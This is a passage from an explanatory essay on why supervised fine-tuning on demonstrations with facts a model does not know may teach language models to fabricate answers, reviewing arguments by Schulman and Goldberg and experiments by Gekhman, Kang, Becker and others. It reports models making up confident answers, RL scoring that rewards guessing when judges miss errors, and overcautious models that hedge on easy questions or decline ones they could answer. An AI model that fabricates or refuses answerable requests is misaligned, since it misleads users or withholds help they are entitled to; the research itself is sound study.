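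The missing knowledge can also be the result of a calculation. A writer might multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator and write down only the result, 7,006,652. A model that can't do this multiplication without a calculator learns from such examples to produce a number of about the right length. In principle, developers could avoid the problem by putting everything the writer used into the prompt, but people rely on too much background knowledge for that to be practical. If the developers leave something out, the model guesses the missing part, and they can't tell from the answer that it guessed.

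### When the writer knows less than the model

The formula also describes the opposite mistake. If the model knows 90 answers and the writers know 50 of them, a model that imitates the writers perfectly says "I don't know" to 40 questions it could have answered. Likewise, a model that is good at arithmetic will use a calculator as often as a person who needs one, even if using it takes a little time.

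A model that is too hesitant about what it knows wastes effort and seems less capable than it is, but it is usually less dangerous than one that invents answers. The same model can sound too sure about the writers' specialities and too hesitant about subjects it knows better than they do. Pretraining a base model on more facts reduces the guessing but also creates more cases where the model knows the answer and the writer doesn't. However much the model knows, the SFT loss doesn't reward it for matching its confidence to its own knowledge.

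### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, he pictured a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts from its training text. In this picture, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that uses the graph to produce an answer.

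Schulman compared two training examples. The first asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, which is science fiction. The base model already contains this fact, so it learns only to give correct answers. The second asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the base model doesn't contain the answer, "Solo", it learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman added that training on incorrect answers can instead cause a model to withhold information.

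Schulman goes further than the formula, which describes only what a perfect imitator would do with unlimited examples. He claims that training on a few questions like the one about Han Solo could change how the model answers questions about quite different subjects.

Goldberg, whose essay from the same month builds on Schulman's talk, limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. It does not apply to prompts that supply a text to work from, as in summarising or translating, or to prompts that ask for something creative, such as a story.

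For those questions, Goldberg argues that the effect of SFT depends on whether the model already knows the answer in a demonstration. If it does, SFT teaches it to use its knowledge, which is what developers want. If it doesn't, it may simply memorise the question and its answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, since nobody trains a chat model just to answer the questions in its training set. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. This last problem gets worse as the training works better in general.

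Goldberg finds this more convincing than two other arguments for RL. The first is that SFT penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstrator, but he points out that SFT works well in practice anyway. The second is that demonstrations show only correct answers. If they leave out the example that would have corrected a model's mistake, the model may keep making it, whereas in RL the model can try its answer and find out that it is wrong. He thinks this second argument is part of the reason for using RL, though its strength depends on how good the demonstrations are.

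By contrast, he writes that the argument about missing knowledge "provably holds" and that developers therefore must use RL for such questions. That is too strong. His cases show that generalising from unfamiliar facts would be harmful, but they can't show how often models do it. The full argument has four premises:

1. Writers put facts into their answers that the model doesn't know.
2. The model can't tell which of the training answers it could have known.
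3. It learns from the unfamiliar answers a general habit of answering, and not just the individual facts.
4. Later training doesn't undo the habit.

### Does the writer know more?

A base model knows more than any contractor about most subjects, but the argument only requires writers to know more than the model about the question they are answering. Anyone with a search engine can usually manage that. When the prompt contains all the information needed, as in a request to summarise an article, the writer has little or no advantage.

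The gap also depends on how people write the answers. The trainers who wrote demonstrations for ChatGPT could see model-written suggestions, according to OpenAI's launch post. This may have kept some answers closer to what the model already knew, although a conscientious trainer would still have corrected mistakes and added missing facts.

Schulman extended the argument to models trained on other models' answers, such as Alpaca, an early open model that learned from an OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, he predicted that a small network trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate, or make up answers, more often. Goldberg adds that the copy may also learn to abstain where GPT did, even if the copy knows the answer. Gudibande and colleagues measured flat or lower factual scores in such copies, which fits Schulman's prediction, but test scores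 don't distinguish between a model making up an answer it never knew and getting wrong something it used to know.

### Can the model tell what it knows?

Schulman himself thought that language models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions. This seems to contradict the second premise, since a model that recognises unfamiliar questions could treat them differently.

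However, if the writers answer familiar and unfamiliar questions in the same flat tone, a model that can tell them apart still minimises its loss by answering both flatly. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the model's uncertainty doesn't predict when the writer will admit to not knowing.

Imitating human writers can sometimes teach a model useful but incomplete caution, because facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to models too. Suppose the writers answer from memory and say "I don't know" to 2 percent of the questions that the model finds familiar and 40 percent of those it finds unfamiliar. If the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, it will learn to abstain on 40 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

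Paid writers probably give few answers that say "I don't know", because they can look up the answer or skip the question. Ouyang and colleagues generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they didn't have. If writers also skip prompts they lack the expertise to answer, the demonstrations will hardly ever contain an "I don't know".

Developers can deliberately include answers in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a premise or admits a mistake, as Schulman recommended. But it is hard to decide which questions should get these answers, since the writers usually don't know what the model knows. Goldberg gives the example of training a model never to answer questions about people, which would teach it to avoid the topic even when it knew the answer.

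ChatGPT's early behaviour suggests that a model's claims about its knowledge can be unreliable. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rewording.

### Does the model learn a fact or a habit?

Several readers objected to the third premise in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One thought Schulman meant fine-tuning that adjusts only the last layers of a network and leaves its stored facts unchanged. This reader argued that training every layer can teach the model the missing fact. It then amounts to more pretraining, which nobody claims teaches models to lie. Another reader pointed out that training on the Han Solo question makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" the next time someone asks, which is what a developer wants.

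The second reader is right about that question, but a model can learn the fact and the habit from the same example. Take the answer "The film is called Solo." Its loss has two parts:

−log p("The film is called" | x) − log p("Solo." | x, "The film is called")

To reduce the first part, the model has to become more likely to begin a direct answer instead of, say, "I'm not sure". To reduce the second, it has to learn the title. Thousands of other demonstrations also begin with a direct answer, but the title may appear in only one, so the model will probably learn to answer directly before it learns most of the individual facts.

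Repeating the demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives the model more chances to learn the facts in them. InstructGPT's rising loss on held-back demonstrations suggests that it was memorising parts of its training set. By Goldberg's reasoning, memorising is harmless, but a model that has memorised every unfamiliar answer can still have learned to answer new questions directly.

The comparison with pretraining supports the objection less than it seems to. The formula for the perfect imitator applies to any text whose author knew more than the model, including most of a base model's training text. Encyclopaedia entries state years of death without hedging, so a base model continuing a similar entry will fill in a plausible year. Pretraining could therefore cause much of the guessing.

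If so, SFT may make the problem worse or only fail to fix it. SFT changes how often the model guesses when a user asks it something. A base model often doesn't answer at all, but after SFT it nearly always replies as an assistant. If the assistant in the demonstrations always has an answer, the model will too. Users are also more likely to believe an answer addressed to them than an obvious continuation of their text.

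Measuring how strong the habit is in a real model requires experiments. Researchers have since trained models on facts chosen to be familiar or unfamiliar, and Lin, Gao and colleagues, who developed the FLAME method, report that training on unfamiliar knowledge can make a model state more falsehoods.

### Does later training undo the habit?

Schulman and Goldberg both expected RL to help. In Schulman's scheme, imitation teaches a model how to express doubt and RL teaches it when to do so. Goldberg explains that an invented answer will usually be wrong and score badly, so over many attempts the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

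He also sees a practical obstacle, because RL can't reward a model for answering "I don't know" if it never gives that answer. He suggests teaching the phrase first with a few demonstrations and then switching to RL. The model might then use it too often, so he proposes a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. He warns that this is hard to get right.

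RL can still use human-written answers. Goldberg proposes that the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with the human one. For the Han Solo question, the second model would use "Solo" as the answer key. The first model would lose points for guessing a different title, whereas SFT would train it to write "Solo" whether or not it knew the answer.

Ordinary RLHF has no set of correct answers to check the model's answers against. OpenAI gave this as another reason why ChatGPT's errors were hard to fix, saying that during RL there was "currently no source of truth". The company also found that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

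How much this matters depends on how many errors the judges catch. Take the poet's date again, and suppose that judges give 1 point to any year they don't recognise as wrong, take away 1 point for a year they do, and give nothing for abstaining. If q is the share of wrong years they catch, the best guess earns on average

0.4 + 0.6 · (1 − q) − 0.6 · q = 1 − 1.2q

This is above zero when q is below about 83 percent, so judges who catch three quarters of the wrong dates would still train the model to guess. If they also mark refusals down, as the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did, guessing has an even larger advantage over refusing.

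In The Decoder's summary of the talk, Schulman acknowledges that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers don't always have the information to check a claim. Long answers are harder to check because they often mix true and false statements, or contain a single error in a hundred lines of code. A reward model trained on rankings also gives no useful signal of how much more correct the better answer is. The language model needs that kind of information to learn when to stop answering and start expressing doubt.

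The penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its SFT version can also preserve the habit, because it makes no distinction between correcting the model's confidence and any other change. With the penalty described earlier, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_SFT(answer) · e^(reward / β)

Suppose the SFT model abstains on the poet question 1 percent of the time and otherwise draws a year at random, and that the scoring is accurate. On average, answering 1871 scores −0.2, answering any of the other years scores −0.4, and abstaining scores 0. The best model under the penalty abstains only about 13 percent of the time with β at 0.1, but more than 99 percent of the time with β at 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, though their reward model used a different scale, so the figures aren't directly comparable.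 Still, RL can teach a model to abstain if the penalty is weak enough.

InstructGPT learned to sound uncertain without learning when it should. It sometimes hedged on easy questions, and the researchers suspect this is partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The model said there was no way to accurately predict what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

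### What InstructGPT's results show

The same project seems to provide strong evidence against the whole argument. A commenter under Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT's supervised model made things up less often than either the base model or the models trained with RLHF. If SFT teaches fabrication and RL corrects it, the supervised model should have made things up most often.

The commenter had read the results correctly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gives results combined across three model sizes. GPT-3 made up information in 41 percent of its answers, the SFT model in 8 percent and InstructGPT in 17 percent. The accompanying paper gives 21 percent for InstructGPT, which is still between the other two.

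Another commenter replied that the SFT model led only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with the combined figures. If each size counts equally and the SFT model led at only one of them, it must have led there by at least 28 points to have an overall lead of more than 9. Even if the commenter were right about the size, the result would still be worrying, because the largest model was the most capable.

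The type of task is a better answer to the objection. Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up information only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the model should use nothing but the text in the prompt. The human demonstrator had the same text, and so had no hidden knowledge for the model to guess at. Goldberg expects SFT to work well on these tasks, so the SFT model's low rate is compatible with his argument. The result does show, however, that imitating people doesn't make a model less truthful in general.

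It also shows that RLHF can make a model add more unsupported information than it did after SFT. One possible reason is that the labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, while the final evaluation prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness. Differences in length could also contribute, since longer answers have more room for invented details.

The questions in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, are closer to the kind Goldberg had in mind, because the model has to answer them from its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers to the test's 817 questions that a trained classifier labeled true, and the percentage it labeled both true and informative. The last row shows the version usually called InstructGPT, whose RL stage also included some ordinary pretraining text.

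| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2 / 19.3 | 22.0 / 18.6 | 28.4 / 25.1 |
| SFT | 32.4 / 26.7 | 43.6 / 25.3 | 51.5 / 27.1 |
| RLHF | 54.6 / 52.4 | 58.6 / 57.4 | 75.5 / 75.2 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 29.7 / 28.5 | 47.6 / 46.4 | 71.2 / 68.9 |

RLHF without the pretraining text beat SFT at every size, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect. But SFT also gave more true answers than the base model, by 23 points at the largest size. Most of that gain came from true but uninformative answers, such as declining to comment, which made up 24 percent of the SFT model's answers and 3 percent of GPT-3's. Imitation seems to have made this model more evasive, but if the argument were right, it would have guessed more.

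The RLHF model hardly ever gave an uninformative answer, so it didn't improve by learning to abstain. It may have learned to stop repeating myths when it had also learned the truth. That would be a different skill from recognising what it hasn't learned, which TruthfulQA can't measure well because people often write about popular myths and their corrections. Testing the argument requires questions about facts that the base model never learned.

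The researchers also ran the test with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that instruction, 15 percent of the largest SFT model's answers were false and 65 percent were true but uninformative, while GPT-3 gave false answers 56 percent of the time. The SFT model could still decline to answer when the prompt told it to, even after sixteen passes over human-written answers.

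## Experiments with unfamiliar facts in the training answers

To test the guessing argument, researchers need to know which facts in the training answers the base model can't reliably recall. They can't simply read this from the model's parameters, so before training they ask the base model about each fact many times and count how often it answers correctly. Three teams have used this approach to control how a model trains on unfamiliar material and to see how it behaves afterwards.

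### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions, such as where a person was born, made from entries in the Wikidata database. The model had to answer from memory.

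Before training, the researchers asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt they recorded one answer at a temperature of 0 and sixteen at 0.5, which came to 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the facts into four classes.

| Class | Right at temperature 0 | Right at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions | Example |
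|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always | Any number | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes | Any number | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never | At least once | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

An answer counted as right only if it matched the database word for word. The researchers checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were wrong, while the others were rewordings or gave a place or job at a different level of detail. So the model may be able to state a few of the Unknown facts in other words. But there can't be many, because even after fine-tuning on other facts, no model answered more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly.

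Gekhman and colleagues used only real facts, although invented ones would have been guaranteed to be new to the model. Training on invented facts may have different effects from training on real ones. For example, if the model knows that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, training it to answer London teaches it to replace a fact rather than add one. Because they used real facts, any harm they found came from training on true answers.

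### What unfamiliar facts did to familiar ones

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions each, covering twelve types of question, and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained the model for 50 passes over the data, by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about different people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

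Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, however long the training lasted. Sets with more Unknown facts also had fewer familiar ones to learn from, which could have explained the drop, so Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on what was left. After 50 passes, the models trained without the Unknown examples did better than those trained with them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

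The deletion made almost no difference when the researchers used early stopping, keeping the version of the model that did best on a separate set of questions. That version came after five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the familiar training facts but only a few of the unfamiliar ones, which it learned much more slowly. The harm appeared later, as the model memorised the remaining unfamiliar facts.

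Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from all the training sets and all stages of training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the examples are Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8 percent when the model has learned 90 percent of the familiar facts and 10 percent of the Unknown ones. The predicted accuracy falls to 36.4 percent when the model has learned all the facts.

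The linear formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy, but it fits less well at the end of training. After 50 passes, measured accuracy was 38.8 percent with half the examples Unknown and 25.8 percent with all of them Unknown, while the formula gives 36.4 and 28.6 percent. Accuracy seems to fall more steeply than a straight line when nearly all the examples are Unknown.

Training on unfamiliar facts also made the model less accurate on types of question that never appeared in training. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on seven of these types, including who founded an organisation, compared with up to 14 points on the types the model had trained on, such as where a place is located.

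Gekhman and colleagues take this spread to suggest that the model learns a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. However, they define hallucination as factual forgetting, a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. The model might still have the fact but fail to use it, or training might have damaged the stored fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) favours the second explanation. The 2024 experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

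### The value of partly known facts

In another test, each training set contained facts from only one class, except for one set with the natural mix of all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column covers only test questions that were HighlyKnown before training.

| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
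|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

After fifty passes over only Unknown facts, the model could not answer almost half of the questions it had known best. With early stopping, the model trained on the same set answered 95.6 percent of those questions correctly. Training on the natural mix reduced accuracy far less, although more than a third of the facts in it were Unknown. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points between the early stopping point and the end of training.

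The best training facts were those the model knew only partly. With early stopping, a model trained on HighlyKnown facts answered 60.1 percent of MaybeKnown test questions correctly. A model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9 percent correctly and did almost as well on HighlyKnown questions. This is probably because a model needs practice at producing answers it has stored but often misses. A developer who kept only the facts a model always gets right would lose this benefit.

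In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same four classes to two newer models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, and trained both on MaybeKnown facts only. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 29.9 to 33.0 percent for Qwen2 and from 31.6 to 39.2 percent for Llama 3. They didn't report training on the other classes, so their results support the claim that partly known facts help but don't show whether they help most.

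Both models also lost some facts they had known well. About 9 percent of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with about 1 percent of Llama 3's. When the researchers tested Qwen2 twice before fine-tuning, none of its HighlyKnown facts fell that far, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model forget some facts even when the training answers contain nothing wholly new to the base model.

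### Changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions

The design used by Gekhman and colleagues can hardly detect fabrication. In the main experiment, the models always gave an answer, and they got nearly all the Unknown questions wrong regardless of what they were trained on. If training had made a model more likely to fabricate answers, its score would have stayed the same.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) proposes detecting such overconfidence in models trained on invented biographies by measuring their loss on people they have never read about. If there are ten equally likely home towns, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.30. A model that gives one town 91 percent and the others 1 percent each has an average loss of about 4.15, because the town it favors is wrong nine times out of ten.

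Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They changed the answers to the unfamiliar training examples, left the familiar examples alone, and looked at how the model responded to new questions it couldn't answer.

Their hypothesis starts from how training lowers the loss. When a question is familiar, the model can use what it knows to predict the answer. When a question is unfamiliar, the model can't predict the particular answer, but it can learn what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a single "blind guess", the distribution P that gives the smallest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

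P_unf = argmin over P of Σᵢ loss(P, answerᵢ)

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever it met a question beyond its knowledge.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, starting with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to the familiar questions were still spread evenly over all four letters. On the unfamiliar questions in this second set, guessing evenly over four letters gives a loss of 1.39 per question, and guessing evenly between B and C gives 0.69. Training therefore favours guessing between B and C.

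Both models tended to pick the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, one model moved towards an even spread across the answer letters and the other towards B and C, whatever the right answer was. The training sets differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, so those answers must have caused the preference for B and C.

The second test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three training sets:

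- In the ordinary set, every question had its true answer.
- In the relabelled set, familiar questions had their true answers and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- In the control set, equally many questions had "I don't know", but the label didn't depend on whether the question was unfamiliar.

The model trained on the ordinary set gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained on the relabelled set increasingly answered "I don't know" instead. The control model used the phrase too, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Training on many examples of the phrase is therefore not enough to teach a model when to use it.

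This result fits the claim that a model learns a habit from unfamiliar answers as well as the individual facts, because the test questions weren't in the training set and memorising the training answers couldn't have produced the pattern. It also fits Schulman's view that a model has some sense of what it knows, since otherwise the model trained on the relabelled set couldn't have told the two kinds of question apart. The model trained on the ordinary set presumably had the same information but hadn't been trained to use it.

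In a similar test, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Out of every 100 test questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the true answers. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8 percent after 50 passes, so longer training no longer reduced it.

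### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues also trained models with RL, using two scoring rules. Under both rules, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points under one rule and earned 0 under the other.

A blind guess among four letters scores 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 points on average. This is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, but worse if abstaining scores 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed under the first rule and increasingly abstained under the second, as the scoring favoured. Under the second rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 60 percent likely to be right.

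RL can therefore increase guessing as well as reduce it. Each of these models started from an SFT model that already abstained on 40 or 50 percent of questions, so RL could reward abstentions from the start, an advantage that Goldberg considered important.

All these tests used one model with 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues present the results mostly as graphs, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Their definition of unfamiliar is also much looser than that of the Unknown class. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar even if the base model answered it correctly five times out of twelve. They write that how models behave on partly familiar questions needs closer study.

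The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the experiments can't show whether the habit spreads to other kinds of request. The SFT tests also didn't include a training set with the unfamiliar questions removed rather than relabelled. Relabelling both removes unfamiliar answers and adds examples of abstaining, and either change could reduce fabrication.

### Unfamiliar claims in real demonstrations

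Human-written demonstrations are usually paragraphs that mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Becker and colleagues studied such answers in their 3,468 OpenAssistant demonstrations, using the base version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, broke the answers into about 64,000 separate claims. About 62 percent of these needed knowledge that the prompt didn't supply. For each of those claims, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it.

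By this test, 20.6 percent of the knowledge-dependent claims were unfamiliar to the Qwen model, and 19.3 percent were unfamiliar to the base version of Olmo 3 7B. This is good evidence for the first premise of the guessing argument, that writers put facts into their answers that are unfamiliar to the model. In one demonstration, the writer said that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The figure in all ten of the Qwen model's answers was 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

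The true share is probably somewhat lower. The test rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because three of the model's ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. For about 19 percent of the claims that the test marked as unfamiliar, none of the model's answers contradicted the claim.

Becker and colleagues made three versions of the same 1,777 answers to vary the share of known claims. All the remaining knowledge-dependent claims were known in the first version, half were in the second, and none were in the third. They kept the prompts, the training settings and the claims that needed no special knowledge the same. Each version also came with the same 302 examples in which the answer was a refusal, because too little known material remained to answer the prompt.

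The trained models were tested on questions from WildHalu about 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, and on requests for biographies of 500 people who have one. Language models split the answers into claims and checked them against web search results or Wikipedia. The supported share in the table is the percentage of checked claims that the evidence confirmed, excluding refusals. FActScore averages each answer's supported share over all 500 requests and counts a refusal as fully supported.

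| Known claims in training | WildHalu: refusals | Supported share | FActScore | Biographies: refusals | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 86.1 | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 80.4 | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 79.5 | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

The model trained only on known claims made fewer unsupported ones, but there was hardly any difference between 50 and 0 percent. This doesn't look like the roughly straight line that Gekhman and colleagues found. However, the two experiments measured different things. Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of facts that the model used to know, while a biography can also contain fabrications about people the model never knew anything about.

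### How much of the gain comes from refusing

The 31-point gap in FActScore on the biographies is misleadingly large, because the model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 requests and got full marks for each refusal. Without the refusals, its average is about 47, compared with about 38 for the model trained on unfamiliar claims, a gap of roughly 9 points.

Even the remaining gap may partly reflect which people each model wrote about. A model that declines to write about obscure people is left with easier subjects. Becker and colleagues found this kind of selection in a closely related model, which almost always refused on subjects where a model trained with ordinary SFT had made false claims. Such refusals are useful, but they don't make the biographies that the model still writes more accurate.

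Refusing also reduced the amount of true information. Across all the biographies, the model trained only on known claims made 2,679 supported claims and about 2,500 unsupported ones. The model trained on unfamiliar claims made 3,680 supported and about 5,700 unsupported claims, and the model trained on an even mix made 4,268 and about 6,500. The unsupported counts are calculated from the published percentages. The model trained only on known claims therefore made less than half as many unsupported claims as the model trained on unfamiliar ones, but also about a quarter fewer supported claims.

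On WildHalu, refusals explain less of the result. The model trained only on known claims refused more often than the one trained on unfamiliar claims but still made more supported claims in total, 5,418 against 4,458. Both made about 2.5 unsupported claims per answer, so the first model's higher percentage of supported claims came from making more supported claims. The length of the training answers may have contributed, because Becker and colleagues couldn't keep the number of claims in them constant. The answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known version, 13.8 in the mixed version and 12.6 in the unfamiliar one.

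In a separate test, Becker and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with impossible ones about things that don't exist, such as invented concepts. The model trained only on known claims refused far more of the impossible questions than a model trained on the original demonstrations, which shows that the extra refusals weren't random. On two of the three question sets, models trained on claims that were half or entirely unfamiliar refused impossible questions about as rarely as a model trained with ordinary SFT. More of their refusals were also of questions that had a real answer.

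All three models had trained on the same 302 refusals, so refusals alone didn't teach them when to refuse. The blind-guess hypothesis may explain this. When ordinary answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main training response to unfamiliar material. In the other two versions, ordinary answers outnumber refusals by almost six to one, and most of those answers probably contain something unfamiliar. That would also explain why the versions with 50 and 0 percent known claims gave such similar results. A version with 90 or 95 percent known claims would test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

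If the explanation is right, removing unfamiliar claims works partly by making the refusals informative, and might help less without refusals. Becker and colleagues tested a filter that removes claims the base model rates as improbable and adds no refusals. It raised the supported share on biographies from 36.0 to 45.1 percent, and the model refused only three requests. So removing doubtful claims seems to help even when the model doesn't learn to refuse more.

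### Later results and larger models

Gekhman and colleagues cite a compatible result from Ren and colleagues (2024), who used multiple-choice questions and short training runs to compare training sets of only known facts with sets of only unknown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a small amount of new material can markedly increase false answers if all the facts of one type are new to the model. False answers also increased on unrelated sets of questions. The total number of unfamiliar facts may therefore matter less than whether the training set also includes familiar facts of the same type.

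Becker and colleagues' result with FLAME seems to go against the argument. FLAME trains on the base model's own factual answers, which should remove most of the unfamiliar material, but they found no benefit from it. The supported share on biographies was 34.0 percent with FLAME and 36.0 percent with the original human answers. They point out that a base model's own answers can contain fabrications, and training on those may reinforce guessing. The result is therefore evidence against one way of avoiding unfamiliar facts, but we can infer little from it about the harm those facts do.

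The experiments on unfamiliar facts used small or medium-sized base models. The evidence on reasoning models comes from studies that compare whole training procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts in the answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes conflicting findings on whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more (produce plausible but incorrect content). According to the survey, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that SFT followed by RL with checkable rewards can reduce hallucination, while either step alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng (2025) found that RL often increases it even after SFT.

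Becker and colleagues tested the published stages of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on the 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RL, while the supported share rose from 30.7 to 45.7 and then to 51.8 percent. The later stages evidently changed how this model handled people it knew little about, though the comparison can't show which part of the training data was responsible.

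### What the three designs establish together

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. The work on PaLM 2 shows that memorising true but unfamiliar facts can make a model forget facts it had already learned, but that experiment can hardly detect fabrication. The relabelling experiments detect fabrication and show that the answers attached to unfamiliar questions control it, but only for short answers. The OpenAssistant experiment finds a related effect in paragraphs that people wrote for a chat model, although its refusals make the size of the effect hard to judge.

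Together, these experiments are strong evidence that training on unfamiliar facts does more to a model than teach it those facts. They also show two kinds of harm, forgetting and fabrication, that need different remedies. Stopping early prevented most of the factual forgetting in PaLM 2, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent fabrication, because a model can form the habit of answering directly long before it memorises the facts. The OpenAssistant models trained for only five passes, yet those that saw unfamiliar claims still hardly ever refused to write a biography.

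The harm at realistic shares of unfamiliar material is less certain. Training PaLM 2 on a natural mix with more than a third of its facts Unknown reduced accuracy only slightly. The best available comparison for fabrication is less reassuring. Training on the original OpenAssistant demonstrations, in which about four fifths of the knowledge-dependent claims were known, produced a supported share of 36.0 percent on biographies and 76.6 percent on WildHalu, slightly lower than training on the versions with half or none of the claims known. The original set also had more examples and lacked the 302 added refusals. These differences confound the comparison, but it suggests that one unfamiliar claim in five may be enough to keep a model guessing.

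## Is the model guessing or forgetting?

Researchers use "hallucination" for both fabrication, where the model makes up facts it never knew, and factual forgetting, where it gets facts wrong that it knew before fine-tuning. A user who reads a wrong date can't tell which has happened, and a test that only counts right answers doesn't distinguish them either.

Suppose a base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a developer fine-tunes two copies of it. Copy A still answers those 60 correctly but fabricates answers to the other 40, all of them wrong. Copy B has forgotten 10 of the 60 and answers those incorrectly, but it says "I don't know" to the 40 that the base model never knew. Copy A is more accurate, at 60 percent to 50, but it makes four times as many false statements.

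Schulman and Goldberg's guessing argument is about errors like copy A's. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on unfamiliar facts, they mostly measured errors like copy B's. Their results support the guessing argument only if the two kinds of error have a common cause.

### Three explanations of forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues compare three explanations for why models forget. They use "hallucination" only for forgetting.

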